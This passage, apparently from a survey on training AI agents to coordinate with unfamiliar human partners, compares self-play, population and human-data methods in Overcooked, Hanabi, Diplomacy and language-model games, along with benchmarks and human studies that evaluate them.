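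The main agent trains partly with copies of itself and partly with these partners, without being told what is blocked. The method assumes that people differ from a self-play agent in roughly the way these partners do, by doing the task competently but taking a different and often slower path.

Kang and colleagues first tried a game in which four agents have to reach four different goals, which can be shared out in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own copies but only 77 with agents from other training runs. Fictitious Co-Play raised the score with agents from other runs to 236, and state blocking raised it to 957. In Coordination Ring, that score was 41 for self-play and 316 for state blocking. In Counter Circuit, it rose from 32 to 168, but fell to 38 when the blocked partners were removed from training.

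Forty people then played 35 one-minute games each, covering seven methods and five kitchens, without knowing which method they were playing with. The state-blocking agent scored highest in every kitchen. Its teams had the fewest collisions per delivery, and players rated its teamwork highest.

The result is impressive because the method used a hundredth of the training steps of the cross-environment agent it beat. However, its designers adjusted the penalty separately for each kitchen, which gave it an advantage. Their settings also list only five procedural environments for the cross-environment agent, so it may not have had the wide range of kitchens it relies on. In Kang and colleagues' cross-play tests, maximum-entropy training with a population of four did worse than Fictitious Co-Play with 30 saved partners. Zhao and colleagues found the reverse with the proxy. No study with people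 has compared state blocking with CoMeDi, hidden-utility self-play or Cross-Environment Co-Play.

### Does the population need to contain anyone like a person?

A designer can keep adding partners without producing one that plays like a person. In Distant Tomato, more seeds would probably have produced more cooks who make onion soup. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee applies only when a training partner is close to the person, and checking this requires observing people. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners if people approach a task differently from what its reward implies. Hidden utilities help only with preferences that a designer thought to include, so the method still relies on some knowledge of people.

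This objection is less damaging in Overcooked than it sounds. In studies with human players, agents that had never seen human play cooperated with people better than self-play agents did. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, they also did better than an agent trained with a model that imitated human play. So either the training populations contained partners who played somewhat like people, or the agents didn't need such partners.

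Sarkar and colleagues examined whether people played like the CoMeDi agent's training partners. They trained a classifier to match situations from games between people and the agent to the eight conventions in its training. In Coordination Ring, 20 of the 25 people most often matched the convention that came from plain self-play, three matched another and two a third. But the classifier could assign situations only to those eight conventions, and in more than half of the 5,000 situations it gave each convention a probability below 50%. The agent's moves also helped create these situations, which may have made people appear more like its training partners than they were.

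The idea that training partners need not closely resemble people has better support. Nobody designed the early versions in Fictitious Co-Play to resemble people, and the untrained ones act almost at random, but the agent did far worse without the early versions. Practice with odd partners probably teaches habits useful with anyone, such as walking around a cook who is in the way or finishing a soup the partner has abandoned. This agrees with the evidence from Gessler and colleagues that unfamiliar positions cause many of the failures in these kitchens. It also means that success there is weaker evidence about how an agent would handle conventions that only people share.

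The tasks in these studies are very narrow. In every one, a person and an agent made soup in a small kitchen that both could see in full, and the timed games lasted about a minute or less. Most of the kitchens were the five that Carroll and colleagues introduced, and two of the studies used only two kitchens. Participants often had a reason to pursue the score regardless of their own preferences. Strouse and colleagues paid them for each soup, and Sarkar and colleagues warned that they might reject people who consistently failed to score. The free play in the hidden-utility study was an exception, and people there clearly preferred some agents to others even though scores in two of the kitchens later turned out about equal.

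None of these studies tested people in a game like Hanabi, where players learn conventions such as the finesse from one another. A population of self-play agents could develop thousands of its own conventions without developing the finesse, and general skill at cooking tasks would not help an agent interpret it.

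## How much does learning from human play help?

Records of human games could teach an agent conventions that people learn from one another, such as the finesse in Hanabi. Diplomacy is a good test of how much these records help, because researchers have trained closely related agents with and without them and had both kinds play with people.

### One stranger among six copies

DORA, which learned entirely by self-play, beat top players at two-player Diplomacy, where the minimax theorem applies. Bakhtin and colleagues also trained it from scratch for the full seven-player game. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of its number of supply centres divided by the sum of everyone's squares. Seven equally good players would therefore average one seventh, or 14.3%.

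To test how agents perform with unfamiliar players, the researchers had one agent play against six copies of another. Their main comparison was SearchBot, an earlier agent that plans one turn ahead using a model trained to imitate human play. They also trained a human-started agent, which used much of DORA's learning method but began with networks trained on human games. The margins in the table are one standard error.

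| Lone agent | Six copies of | Lone agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% ± 1.5 |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% ± 0.4 |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% ± 1.0 |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% ± 0.7 |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% ± 2.4 |
| SearchBot | Human-started agent | 0.5% ± 0.2 |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% ± 0.7 |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% ± 0.4 |

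A single DORA among six SearchBots scored less than an equal share (14.3%), and so did a single SearchBot among six DORAs. This means neither agent was simply stronger than the other. Two runs of DORA that differed only in their random seed also did poorly against each other.

The rules on support offer a possible explanation. Suppose two neighbouring powers want to take a province from a third. One has to move in while the other supports exactly that move. Either division of roles works, so each is a stable convention. But if both powers move in, their equal forces block each other, and if both order support, neither moves. Six copies of one agent follow the same conventions, while the seventh player may have learned different ones.

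Bakhtin and colleagues take the results as strong evidence that seven-player Diplomacy has several incompatible equilibria, which can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. The evidence is indirect, because self-play with seven players may not reach an equilibrium at all. A lone agent also faces positions that didn't come up in training, and may lose partly because it plays them badly.

### Why a human starting point wears off

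Against six SearchBots, the agent that started from human play scored more than three times as much as DORA. But a fixed clone of human play also supplied its candidate moves throughout training, and the researchers stopped its training early.

Most of the benefit disappeared when self-play could change those suggestions. In the later Diplodocus paper, Bakhtin and colleagues retrained these agents and tested them in games with a mix of other programs. The version with fixed suggestions scored 20%, the version that could change them scored 15%, and DORA scored 13%, each with a standard error of one point. The human start alone therefore added about two points, hardly more than noise. The unrestricted agents also became worse at predicting human moves as training continued.

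Self-play gives an agent no reason to keep the conventions it started with. In the A-or-B game, starting from human play would still be enough. If people nearly always choose A, two copies that begin by imitating them score best by choosing A, so they keep choosing it. But Diplomacy has far more conventions, and some may differ by only a single order. Training can keep any small change that helps the copies or makes no difference to their score, and each change affects which later ones help. The copies can therefore drift far from human play without their joint score ever dropping. Paquette and colleagues saw this in 2019, when self-play made their imitation-trained agent stronger among agents like itself but weaker among agents that imitated people.

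Designers can prevent some of this drift by using the human data throughout training. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018), Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced a method that trains an agent on self-play and recorded human actions at the same time. According to *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), the data widens the human convention's "basin of attraction", the set of starting points from which self-play arrives at that convention.

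In the A-or-B game, two copies that choose A with probability p move towards B only if p is below 0.5. Suppose people choose B, and training gives an extra 4 points for matching them. B then scores higher when 10(1 − p) + 4 is greater than 10p, so any start below p = 0.7 leads to B. A start above 0.7 still leads to A, so a weak incentive to match human data can fail.

### Planning with a penalty for unusual moves

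Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied the pull towards human play while the agent plans each move. Their method, piKL, starts from a behavioural clone τ, which gives the probability that a person would choose each action. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximizes

expected reward − λ × D(π ‖ τ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

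D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/τ(a))

The penalty for diverging from τ, the model of human play, is zero when π and τ are identical and grows as π favours actions that people rarely take. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty. Once the search has run long enough, the probability of action a is proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's expected reward.

Suppose people choose action A nine times in ten and action B once in ten, and the agent expects a score of 0.20 from A and 0.25 from B. Always choosing B gives a divergence from human play of log 10, or about 2.3. The table shows the value of each choice after the penalty.

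| | Always A | Always B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High λ (0.1) | 0.189 | 0.020 | B 15% of the time |
| Low λ (0.01) | 0.199 | 0.227 | B 94% of the time |

At the high setting, the agent plays much as people do and only leans towards the better move, while at the low setting it nearly always takes the better move. If A and B were equally good, the exponential terms would cancel and the agent would choose A nine times in ten at either setting. The human data can therefore break ties between equally rewarding moves, which the agents in the lever game had no way to do.

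The same formula also models people better than plain cloning does. Clones in chess, Go and Diplomacy play worse than the people they imitate. Jacob and colleagues found that in Diplomacy, piKL could predict human moves at least as accurately as the clone while playing much better.

### Why Diplodocus plays differently from the people it models

Diplodocus combines DORA's training procedure with a version of piKL that uses several values of λ. The tournament version plans a turn as follows.

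1. A network proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each of the seven players.
2. The search draws a λ for each player at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and each simulated player picks from its proposals by the piKL rule.
3. The search works out how well each proposal would have done and repeats the second step many times, so that the simulated players adjust to one another.
4. The agent plays the policy that the search found for its own seat at λ = 0.0001.

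On the first turn it uses higher values, which makes its openings more varied and more like those of people.

A range of λ values can represent both players who follow habit closely and players who look harder for the best move, whereas a single λ would treat everyone as equally prone to human habits and mistakes. The range also corrects a fault in the clone, which blunders more often than people do when a mistake would have severe consequences.

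The agent does not need to imitate anyone. If its neighbours are likely to support a certain attack because people usually do, that attack already has a higher expected reward, so a player with a low λ will choose it. Diplodocus can therefore follow human conventions where others depend on them and depart from human habit elsewhere. If it assumed that everyone else also had a very low λ, its training would again be close to ordinary self-play.

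At the opposite extreme, Bakhtin and colleagues trained BRBot as a best response to the clone. They set λ to zero for BRBot's own seat and assumed that all the other players act exactly as the clone does. BRBot can therefore learn to exploit blunders that the clone makes but real people seldom do.

### Two hundred games with people

Bakhtin and colleagues then ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent. The players knew that an agent was present but not which player it was, and the organizers paid them by the hour to discourage collusion. The ranking covers the 43 participants with at least five games and adjusts for the strength of each player's opponents and the power the player drew.

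| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked person | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

High and Low refer to the values of λ in training. The margins are again one standard error. Diplodocus-High led DORA by 14 points, almost three times the standard error of that difference, so human data very probably helped. It led BRBot by only four points, less than the standard error of that difference (about 5.7), so the tournament can't show that Diplodocus's way of using the data is better. The gap was clearer in games among programs, where the two Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%, each with a standard error of one point, but those games had no human opponents.

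Three expert players also judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

The expert player Markus Zijlstra recalled Diplodocus making moves with no tactical purpose to signal cooperation, as people do, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026). But he also saw it often give up areas that people would consider vital and push into areas that were easier to defend.

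However, winning doesn't prove good cooperation, as Cicero shows. Meta built this agent to play the version of Diplomacy in which players negotiate in words, combining a planner with a language model trained on human games. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports 24 games in which two to four people played and Cicero filled the other three to five seats. Cicero won 20 of them, but with that many seats it would have won many by chance. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) attributes this success mainly to better strategy and much less to communication.

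Few tasks have as many recorded human games as Diplomacy. For tasks with little human data, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, suggest reversing the usual order of training. They first train a self-play agent in many Overcooked kitchens, then adjust it to imitate the few recorded human games. Because the model can already make soup, the human data is needed only to train it on how people differ from a skilled player. When paired with simulated people, agents trained with these models did better than self-play agents, while agents trained with ordinary clones did worse than self-play agents. Yang and colleagues did not test the agents with real people.

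### A language model bargains with its copy

Language models begin with much more human data than any Diplomacy agent. Before playing a game, a model has learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including examples of how people bargain and describe things. It can therefore at least use English from the first round of self-play.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested this with a bargaining game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each has private point values for them. They exchange messages and then submit separate proposals. If the proposals don't fit together, both players get nothing. The researchers could change how far the players' interests agreed by changing the reward to

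own points + w × partner's points

With w = 0, each player tries to maximize only its own points, though both still need to reach a deal. With w = 1, both try to maximize their combined points, and with w = −1, the game is zero-sum.

In each round of training, GPT-3.5 played 500 games with a copy of itself, and the researchers then trained it to imitate the dialogues that scored above average. They ran up to ten rounds. Sixty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk also played 1,175 games with models from different rounds, earning 20 cents a point. The table gives average scores, with the best result after training.

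| Reward | With copy, before | With copy, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points (w = 0) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Shared total (w = 1) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

Most of the improvement carried over to people. This is only a partial exception to the pattern in Overcooked and Hanabi, because the model mainly learned to follow the rules. At first it invented items, contradicted itself and reached a deal with a copy of itself in just 6.8% of games. With w = 0, its scores with people rose over the rounds because it completed more games, but its deals didn't improve. When Liao and colleagues counted only games that ended in a deal, the correlation fell from 0.29 to −0.04.

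The model also still did worse with people than with a copy of itself. After ten rounds with a shared total, two copies of the model reached a deal in 91% of games, compared with 64% for the model and a person. In 90% of games, two copies found a division that couldn't be improved for one player without hurting the other, while the model and a person did so in 38%. Scores with people had started to fall before the tenth round. Drift could explain this, but the model's dialogues had also grown longer, and people sometimes didn't read its messages to the end.

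Training on a small amount of human play helped about as much as all the self-play. After training on 300 human games, the model with w = 0 averaged 4.8 points with people, and two rounds of self-play raised this to 5.7. Liao and colleagues suggest two reasons self-play did so little harm. Ten rounds may be too few for a model to adapt to its copy's quirks, and a model trained on many people's writing may behave somewhat like a varied population.

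Self-play failed in the strictly competitive version of the game, where theory gives the most reason to expect it to work. The model learned to reach deals with its copy, but in preliminary tests it usually could not reach one with people, and it didn't improve against GPT-4 either. The minimax theorem guarantees a minimum expected score against any opponent only for an equilibrium strategy, and training a model to imitate its own better games does not necessarily produce one.

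### Current models with human partners

Models newer than GPT-3.5 rarely break the rules of a simple game. Recent studies with people suggest that the human prior gives a model a good start but doesn't fully solve the problem of cooperating with humans.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test. Two partners see ten abstract figures made of triangles and other simple shapes. One describes a figure, the other picks it out, and then they swap roles. Each figure comes up five times in 50 turns, so a pair can settle on a name for it, such as "the ice skater". The researchers compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs, using the model as it stood in October 2025. The 109 people whose data they kept weren't told whether their partner was a person.

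| Pair | Correct in first block | Correct in last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

This is the usual gap between playing with a copy and playing with a person, although nobody had trained GPT-5 by self-play in this game. People mostly compared the figures to familiar things and cut their descriptions from 20 words to six. Two copies of GPT-5 mostly described the shapes, and their descriptions were still 56 words long at the end. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that the model didn't adopt.

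Jones and colleagues then wrote instructions telling the model to use analogies and shorten its messages over time. They adjusted the wording of these instructions in games between copies of the model until the descriptions looked human. When the model played with people, the new instructions brought message length down to the human level and improved accuracy somewhat. But pairs of a person and the model still made clearly more mistakes than two people did, and the partners' wording overlapped less. The style was easy to copy, so the remaining difference probably lies in how people and the model see the figures and interpret each other's descriptions.

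Training aimed at the problem can help. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trained a model by rewarding it for being understood and penalizing long messages. When the model described photographs to human listeners, its messages became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by 16%. The model was always the speaker, so it never had to adopt a name that a person had proposed.

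Knowledge of human culture might also help a model choose the same focal point as a person. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, in which people tried to choose what others would choose. In the main comparison, seven open models agreed with one another about as often as people did on the Amsterdam questions, but less often on the Nottingham ones. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to people closed this gap, while longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

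These scores measure agreement within a group, so a high score doesn't mean that a model would match a person's choices. For example, seven models could all choose the middle option while people all chose the first. On the Nottingham questions, the model the researchers examined favoured central options more than people did.

Some tasks need less of this shared understanding. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person shared a maze. Only one of them could move each turn, and either could reach the target. The model saw the whole maze and decided who should move. When the person had the shorter route, GPT-5.6 Sol involved them on 82.5% of first turns, and otherwise it always moved itself. This is a sensible division of work, but only four people played, all co-authors. The model also recommended a direction whenever it gave the person the first move, so the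 pair hardly needed a convention.

In *Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026), pairs had to recreate a target layout by giving and following instructions in words. Human-model teams ended with lower scores than teams of two models, mainly because they got the proportions of individual elements wrong. People built up their instructions gradually, while most models described the whole layout at once. The study had no teams of two people, so the lower scores may partly reflect how hard it is for people to describe proportions in words, whoever their partner is.

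Newer models have mostly been tested with artificial teammates. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 models on tasks that each model could solve alone. Gemini 4 Argon did best, with 82.2 out of 100 at its high reasoning setting. At the usual settings, the leading models scored above 95% when their teammates behaved well, but these models found the best deal for the team only 14% of the time when a teammate pressed for its own share. The teammates were fixed scripts and other language models, so the scores don't measure how well these models would work with people.

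### Can a model stand in for the people?

A designer could train an assistant with a language model that plays the user, without collecting new human data. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) compared this with using a simulated user trained on human records. They started from one small assistant and trained it in conversation with different simulated users. One was a model told to act as a user, and another was the same model after further training on what real users had written to chatbots. Everything else stayed the same, including the judges that gave the reward.

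In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the model of real users won 58% against the untrained assistant and 57% against the one trained with the role-playing model. The role-playing model wrote tidy, cooperative messages, whereas real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. In a separate test on real users' requests, the benefit was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding, where the answer depends less on understanding the person.

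A larger role-playing model brought no clear improvement on those requests, but a larger model of real users did. This suggests that the role-playing model lacked human data rather than general ability. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a similar result with a stronger role-playing model, GPT-5.5. Assistants trained with it did worse than assistants trained with a fairly small model of human users, although the tests used only simulated users.

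## Do the benchmarks measure cooperation with real people?

Suh and colleagues found that a poor stand-in for people makes a poor training partner. Testing agents with a poor stand-in is also unreliable. Researchers often compare methods without human participants, and those comparisons are useful only to the extent that they predict how well the methods work with people.

### Three tests that can disagree

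Cross-play tests whether agents from separate training runs can work together. Testing with a human proxy measures how well an agent works with one model of recorded human play. In a study with people, the score also depends on how quickly participants learn the agent's habits, and researchers can ask them what they thought of the agent.

*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared five methods in Overcooked using several kinds of partner. One of the methods, COLE, trains an agent with a population that keeps changing. The table ranks the methods in Counter Circuit, with 1 as the best.

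| Test partner | Hidden-utility | Fictitious Co-Play | Maximum-entropy | COLE | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Human proxy | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Self-play agents | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The hidden-utility agent did best with people, but came third with the proxy and fourth with a pool of self-play agents. COLE did best with the self-play agents and came fourth with people.

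Wang and colleagues measure agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

1 − 6 Σd² / (n³ − n)

where n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1. Between people and the proxy, two methods are each two places apart, so Σd² is 8 and the correlation is 0.6. Between people and the self-play agents, it is only 0.1. The rankings agreed better in Coordination Ring, where the correlations with the human ranking were 0.9 for the proxy and 0.7 for the self-play agents. Plain self-play came last with every kind of partner in both kitchens, so the choice of partner mainly affects comparisons among the newer methods.

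### How cloned proxies go wrong

Most proxies are behavioural clones, and many, like those of Carroll and colleagues, learn from only a handful of games. A clone learns what people did in the positions they reached, so a mistake that people rarely make puts it in a position with few or no examples, where it is likely to make another. This is probably why the Overcooked clones got stuck.

More data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built a Hanabi benchmark with clones trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%. An agent tested with such a clone loses points for the clone's mistakes as well as its own.

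Unlike a person, a clone also can't learn from one game to the next. The proxies in the Hanabi benchmark do remember the current game, and Dizdarević and colleagues argue that this lets the proxies react to a partner with different conventions. But the recorded players all used the H-Group conventions, so the proxies had few chances to learn how a person adjusts to a partner who doesn't use them.

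Proxies can also lose particular conventions. The human clone that Fukushima and Puphal trained lost the finesse and also did badly with other untouched cards. When it played its newest card without a hint about that card, it failed 95.5% of the time. This is more often than the literal information predicted, whereas people fail less often than predicted.

To check whether cloning itself was at fault, the researchers trained a second clone in the same way on the same number of games, this time played by level 5 off-belief agents. The pattern of conventions in its play correlated at 0.93 with that of the agents it copied, so cloning can preserve conventions that are common in the data. The human clone lost rare ones, and each kind of untouched-card play makes up only about 1% of plays in its training games.

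However, the test may exaggerate the loss. Both clones nearly always scored zero with their own copies, so the researchers measured them in games with a level 5 agent, which hardly ever uses a hint to prompt the play of a different card. Even a clone that had learned the finesse perfectly would treat this agent's ordinary hints as finesses, and its plays would fail. Real people had a similar problem when they played untouched cards with hand-written agents. The second clone's results don't rule this out, since it had copied agents that rarely use the finesse. A fairer test would pair the first clone with people who use the finesse.

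### Choosing test partners by the teammate they need

ZSC-Eval avoids human recordings altogether. It generates its test partners as follows.

1. The program trains pairs of players as in hidden-utility self-play, but adds the partner's random bonuses and penalties for events to the game's own reward, which discourages sabotage. The second player, which maximizes only the game's reward, becomes an approximate best response to that partner.
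2. It counts how often each event happens in the best response's play, which gives a list of numbers θ.
3. It selects a set of partners whose best responses differ as much as possible, and adds earlier, less skilled versions of them.

Wang and colleagues compare the best responses because partners who behave differently may still need the same teammate. A cook who wanders about and one who stands still, for example, both need someone else to make all the soup. The program measures variety by the determinant of a table whose entries are the products θᵢ · θⱼ. With two best responses whose lists are scaled to length 1, this is

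1 − (θ₁ · θ₂)²

The result is 0 if the two do the same things equally often and 1 if they have no events in common.

The researchers also change how they score an agent, dividing its score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response and then averaging the middle half of the results. Suppose an agent scores 40 with a weak partner and 100 with a strong one, and the best responses score 50 and 200. The agent has achieved 80% of what was possible with the weak partner but only 50% with the strong one, even though its raw score with the strong one is higher. On this measure, current methods did worse with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. The methods barely differed in two kitchens, Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, where even self-play did well. Averages that include these kitchens therefore understate the differences between methods.

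ZSC-Eval's partners reproduced the human ranking exactly in Counter Circuit but did no better than the proxy in Coordination Ring. So the evidence that they predict human results better than a proxy comes from one kitchen and five methods, one of which was last in every test. ZSC-Eval's partners also closely resemble those used in hidden-utility training, even though Wang and colleagues criticize tests whose partners come from the same process as an agent's training partners. This resemblance could favour the hidden-utility agent, which ranked one place higher with ZSC-Eval's partners than with people in Coordination Ring. The designer also still has to list the events that matter, as the researchers acknowledge.

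### A Hanabi challenge with hidden proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues still used human data but tried to make the proxies more robust. They trained the clones further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original clone. If τ is the clone and π the proxy, the penalty is proportional to D(τ ‖ π), whereas piKL uses D(π ‖ τ). D(τ ‖ π) grows without limit as the proxy's probability of a move approaches zero, if the clone sometimes makes that move. This penalty should therefore help preserve less common human moves if the clone learned them.

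The extra training cut zero scores to 0.34% of games or fewer, but made the proxies somewhat less like people. The two-player proxies predicted 63% of human moves in games not used in training, 3 and 8 percentage points less than the clones they came from. On average, they gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played. But according to Fukushima and Puphal, plays that follow a hint to a different card make up only about 2% of plays in the benchmark's public games, so a proxy could stop making them and still match people on these averages. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate check would be games between the proxies and people.

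Entrants to the challenge never receive the proxies. They register an experiment in advance and play one set of 1,000 games with them through an online interface, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies' quirks. Entrants also receive only 3,079 human games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, a limit meant to encourage methods that need little human data. No released game scored below 13, so these games contain few examples of teams playing very badly. An optional second part tests how well an agent predicts human moves.

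The table shows the average scores of the researchers' own baselines with the proxies. The last row is only for reference, because it uses the full collection of games and so could not be an entry.

| Method | Human games used | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | None | 21.04 | Not tested |
| Trained with a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
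| Other-Play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone refined by self-play | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Trained with a clone of all games | All games | 22.59 | 18.80 |

The best two-player entry used no human games. Human data can still help, since an agent trained with a clone of the full collection scored 22.59, almost as much as the proxies scored with each other (22.76). The entry's result suggests that researchers don't yet know how to get enough out of two thousand games. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025, played only 100 games in each setting, and its results are a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026.

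This was also the first test of Fictitious Co-Play in Hanabi. The Fictitious Co-Play agent trained with 144 saved partners from 36 self-play runs, but scored seven points less than the off-belief agent. The researchers trained only one such agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, the result fits the suspicion that a population of self-play agents doesn't contain the conventions people teach one another.

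The off-belief agent came within two points of the proxies' own score, even though off-belief agents hardly use the finesse. Either the finesse adds little to the score, or the proxies use it less than people do. The choice of proxy clearly matters, because the level 4 agent averaged only 16.76 with the older clone of Board Game Arena players. The two proxies were trained differently and copied different communities, and either could explain the difference in scores.

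Predicting people and cooperating with them were also different skills. Among the two-player baselines, the plain clone was the best at predicting human moves and the worst at playing with the proxies. The agent trained with a clone predicted human moves very badly but came second in play.

### When people prefer the partner that scores no better

Even a perfect proxy would measure only the score. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña et al., 2021) tested whether people like the agents that score well. The experiment compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, a hand-written program that uses common human conventions. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with one agent and three with the other. The researchers varied the order and didn't tell participants which agent they were playing with.

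The agents' scores did not differ significantly (p = .71). But people favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about which agent was better, including which they preferred, trusted and understood. The only question without a clear answer was which agent took more mental effort. Some participants said that Other-Play took little effort because they had given up trying to work with it. One complained that the agent threw away the information it received.

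The 19 more experienced players rated Other-Play much lower than the 10 less experienced players did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, yet all three reported the strongest preference they could for SmartBot. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

With 29 people and uncontrolled decks, the study can't show that the agents score equally well, only that any difference was too small to detect. The preference is much better established. But the study tested only one agent of each kind, so it couldn't determine whether people dislike learned agents in general or Other-Play's conventions in particular.

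People evidently don't object to learned agents as such. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with eight agents, in which 241 people played four games with each of two agents, and only the last three with each counted. Participants then rated teamwork, trust, predictability and other qualities, and the researchers added these scores into a single teamwork rating. The learned off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, while Other-Play did about as well as SmartBot.

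The researchers then tested which measurements predict the teamwork rating. The table shows correlations with and without an agent that moves at random, because including that agent makes almost any measure of competence look predictive.

| Measurement | With random agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with own copy | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with other runs of the same method | Not available | 0.23 |
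| Score with unrelated agents | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How far moves depend on the partner's last move | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

When the random agent was excluded, an agent's score with unrelated agents was not significantly related to how people rated it. Other-Play and another agent, Any-Play, scored highest with unrelated agents, but people rated both low. An agent's score with people only weakly predicted its rating, even though participants earned an extra dollar for each point they averaged.

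The stronger predictors may not apply to other agents. Without the random agent, the study has only seven agents, three of them off-belief agents. These three also had the most varied actions, so the correlation may just reflect that people liked them. The researchers doubt that people would welcome variety in every task. In manufacturing, they note, people might want a partner that always does the same thing.

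More direct evidence comes from a button that participants could press when a move looked questionable. In 43% of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent had enough information to rule out that the card was playable. Such moves are rare in games between agents, which helps explain why an average score doesn't reveal them. A designer could penalize them in training without collecting human data.

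### Questionnaires about cooperation

Each of these studies used its own questions, which makes their ratings hard to compare. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two standard questionnaires. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers a partner's conduct in a single task, such as whether it made its aims clear, behaved predictably and responded to guidance. The Teaming Perception Scale covers the sense of being a team, including the person's own contribution and the partner's support. Both also have versions for human partners.

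The researchers tested the questionnaires with 409 people in three studies, and report that both could distinguish better partners from worse ones. In the Hanabi study, 94 students played two games each with a person, a rule-based agent and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The students learned whether their partner was a person or a machine after playing but before filling in the questionnaires, so a higher rating for the human partner could partly reflect attitudes towards machines. The comparison between the two agents avoids this problem, but the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based agent, so it doesn't represent current methods well.

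### What the human studies leave uncertain

Most participants play with an agent for only minutes, which is enough to measure a first meeting but not to judge a long-term partner. In the 2021 Hanabi study, scores rose from the first set of three games to the second, probably because people were learning. With more practice, people might do as well with a self-play agent that has simple, consistent habits as with an agent that adapts, so the ranking of methods after a minute of Overcooked may not hold after a week.

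Participants are often online workers or students, and many are paid more for higher scores. Who the participants are and how they are paid matter most for conclusions about what people want from a partner. For example, the experienced Hanabi players' dislike of Other-Play would have been much harder to see among beginners.

The benchmarks also cover a narrow range of tasks. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* counts more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination that use Overcooked. The Hanabi benchmark gives a reason to doubt that training with varied partners can replace human data in games where players are taught conventions.

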